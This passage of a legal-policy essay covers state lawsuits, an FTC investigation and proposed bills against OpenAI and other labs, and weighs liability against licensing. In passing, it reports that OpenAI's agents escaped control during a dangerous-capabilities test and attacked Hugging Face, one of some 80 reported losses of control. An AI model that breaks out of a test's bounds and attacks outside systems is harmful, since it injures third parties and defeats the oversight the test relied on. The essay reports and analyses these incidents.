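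The legal theory suits the first of these much better than the others, because a claim has to matter to consumers to count as deceptive. Someone asking how to stop a sedative would care whether ChatGPT's medical answers are reliable. She might not care how OpenAI isolates its experiments, and Hugging Face wasn't hurt because it believed an advertisement. A deception rule also punishes a company that promises careful testing and doesn't do it, while a company that promised nothing could run the same experiment without breaking the rule.

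Some of the states want much more than honest advertising. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. A state judge who granted this would be creating something close to a licensing system under a law against misleading consumers.

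California filed a different kind of case on November 16, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which under state law includes any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares and doesn't require a sale, so it fits an attack on strangers fairly well. In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models. The state is applying *Larsen*'s reasoning about car collisions to an experiment.

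| Action | Main legal basis | What the government wants | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI, June | Public nuisance, among other claims | Penalties, including from OpenAI's chief executive personally | Pending; OpenAI is trying to avoid a state jury |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October | Consumer-protection laws | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages; in some cases, limits on self-improving models | Pending in eight state courts |
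| California against OpenAI, November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | Pending |
| FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, October | Unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony | Under way; no charges announced |

The details on Florida come from Stan and from Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

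The penalties in California could be trivial or huge, depending on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state named two parts of OpenAI. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians. The court-ordered changes might matter more than the penalties. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, so the case could at least make the rest public.

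OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that California was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to the other labs would have been a decent defense in a recall case, like the one General Motors won because its brakes were no worse than its competitors'. It is weaker against a charge of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand found that tugboat owners should have had working radios even though most other owners didn't supply them.

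OpenAI has responded to the eight states by pointing to its parental controls and other protections for children. Fortune notes that all the states' examples may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The timing could limit what a court orders OpenAI to change, but it wouldn't excuse earlier deception. The states may also get what they want without a ruling. In August, Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children.

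The FTC's investigation covers both kinds of danger too. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, asking about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives less than two weeks later. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Separately, a federal task force that the FTC's chairman helps lead announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately.

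Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. This would remove the main uncertainty in the woman's case, but it would probably help Hugging Face less, since the agents that attacked it had never reached a customer. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

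Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Criminal liability would partly address the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company can't pay a trillion dollars. But serious crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness, and OpenAI's staff didn't want their agents to attack anyone.

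### Lawsuits afterwards or permission beforehand

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should be the foundation for governing advanced AI. It replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. The best argument for Weil's view is that a regulator has to know which precautions to demand, whereas liability leaves that decision to the company, which knows its own system best, and makes it pay for getting the decision wrong.

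Liability makes a company more careful only if it expects to pay for the harm, and some harms come about through its competitors. If one lab pushes ahead, others may hurry and take less care. Weil, writing on the Institute for Law & AI's website, accepts that courts couldn't fairly or practically hold the first lab liable for what the others then do.

People who want approval required before release usually take drug regulation as their model. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries where it was sold. Lawsuits there could compensate the families but couldn't undo the injuries. But requiring approval first also makes sick people wait longer for drugs that work. Sam Peltzman, the economist who doubted the benefits of car regulation, argued in 1973 that tighter American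 drug rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall.

An AI regulator would have a harder time than the FDA deciding what to approve. A drug company can show in a trial that patients did better, and a nuclear engineer can estimate how often a pump or valve fails. No accepted test shows that a very capable model is aligned. Requiring such a test for a license would therefore amount to a ban, at least for now. Supporters of a ban see nothing wrong with that, arguing that nobody would let a company run a reactor it couldn't show to be safe. Opponents answer that the public would lose the benefits of better models, and that companies in other countries might build them anyway.

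A license for release would also have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind of test a licensing agency would demand. A developer would need permission before running such tests, as a drug company needs the FDA's clearance before first trying a new drug on people.

A country can have both systems, as when *Larsen* let people sue carmakers that met every federal standard. Liability and recalls seem better for wrong medical answers, because licensing every update would be slow and a company can afford to pay for the seizures it causes. Prior permission makes more sense for experiments that could do more damage than the company and its insurers could cover. A regulator would have to estimate that damage before the experiment, with little evidence. But courts would have the same difficulty setting Weil's punitive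 damages, and they would be making their estimate after an accident had already happened.
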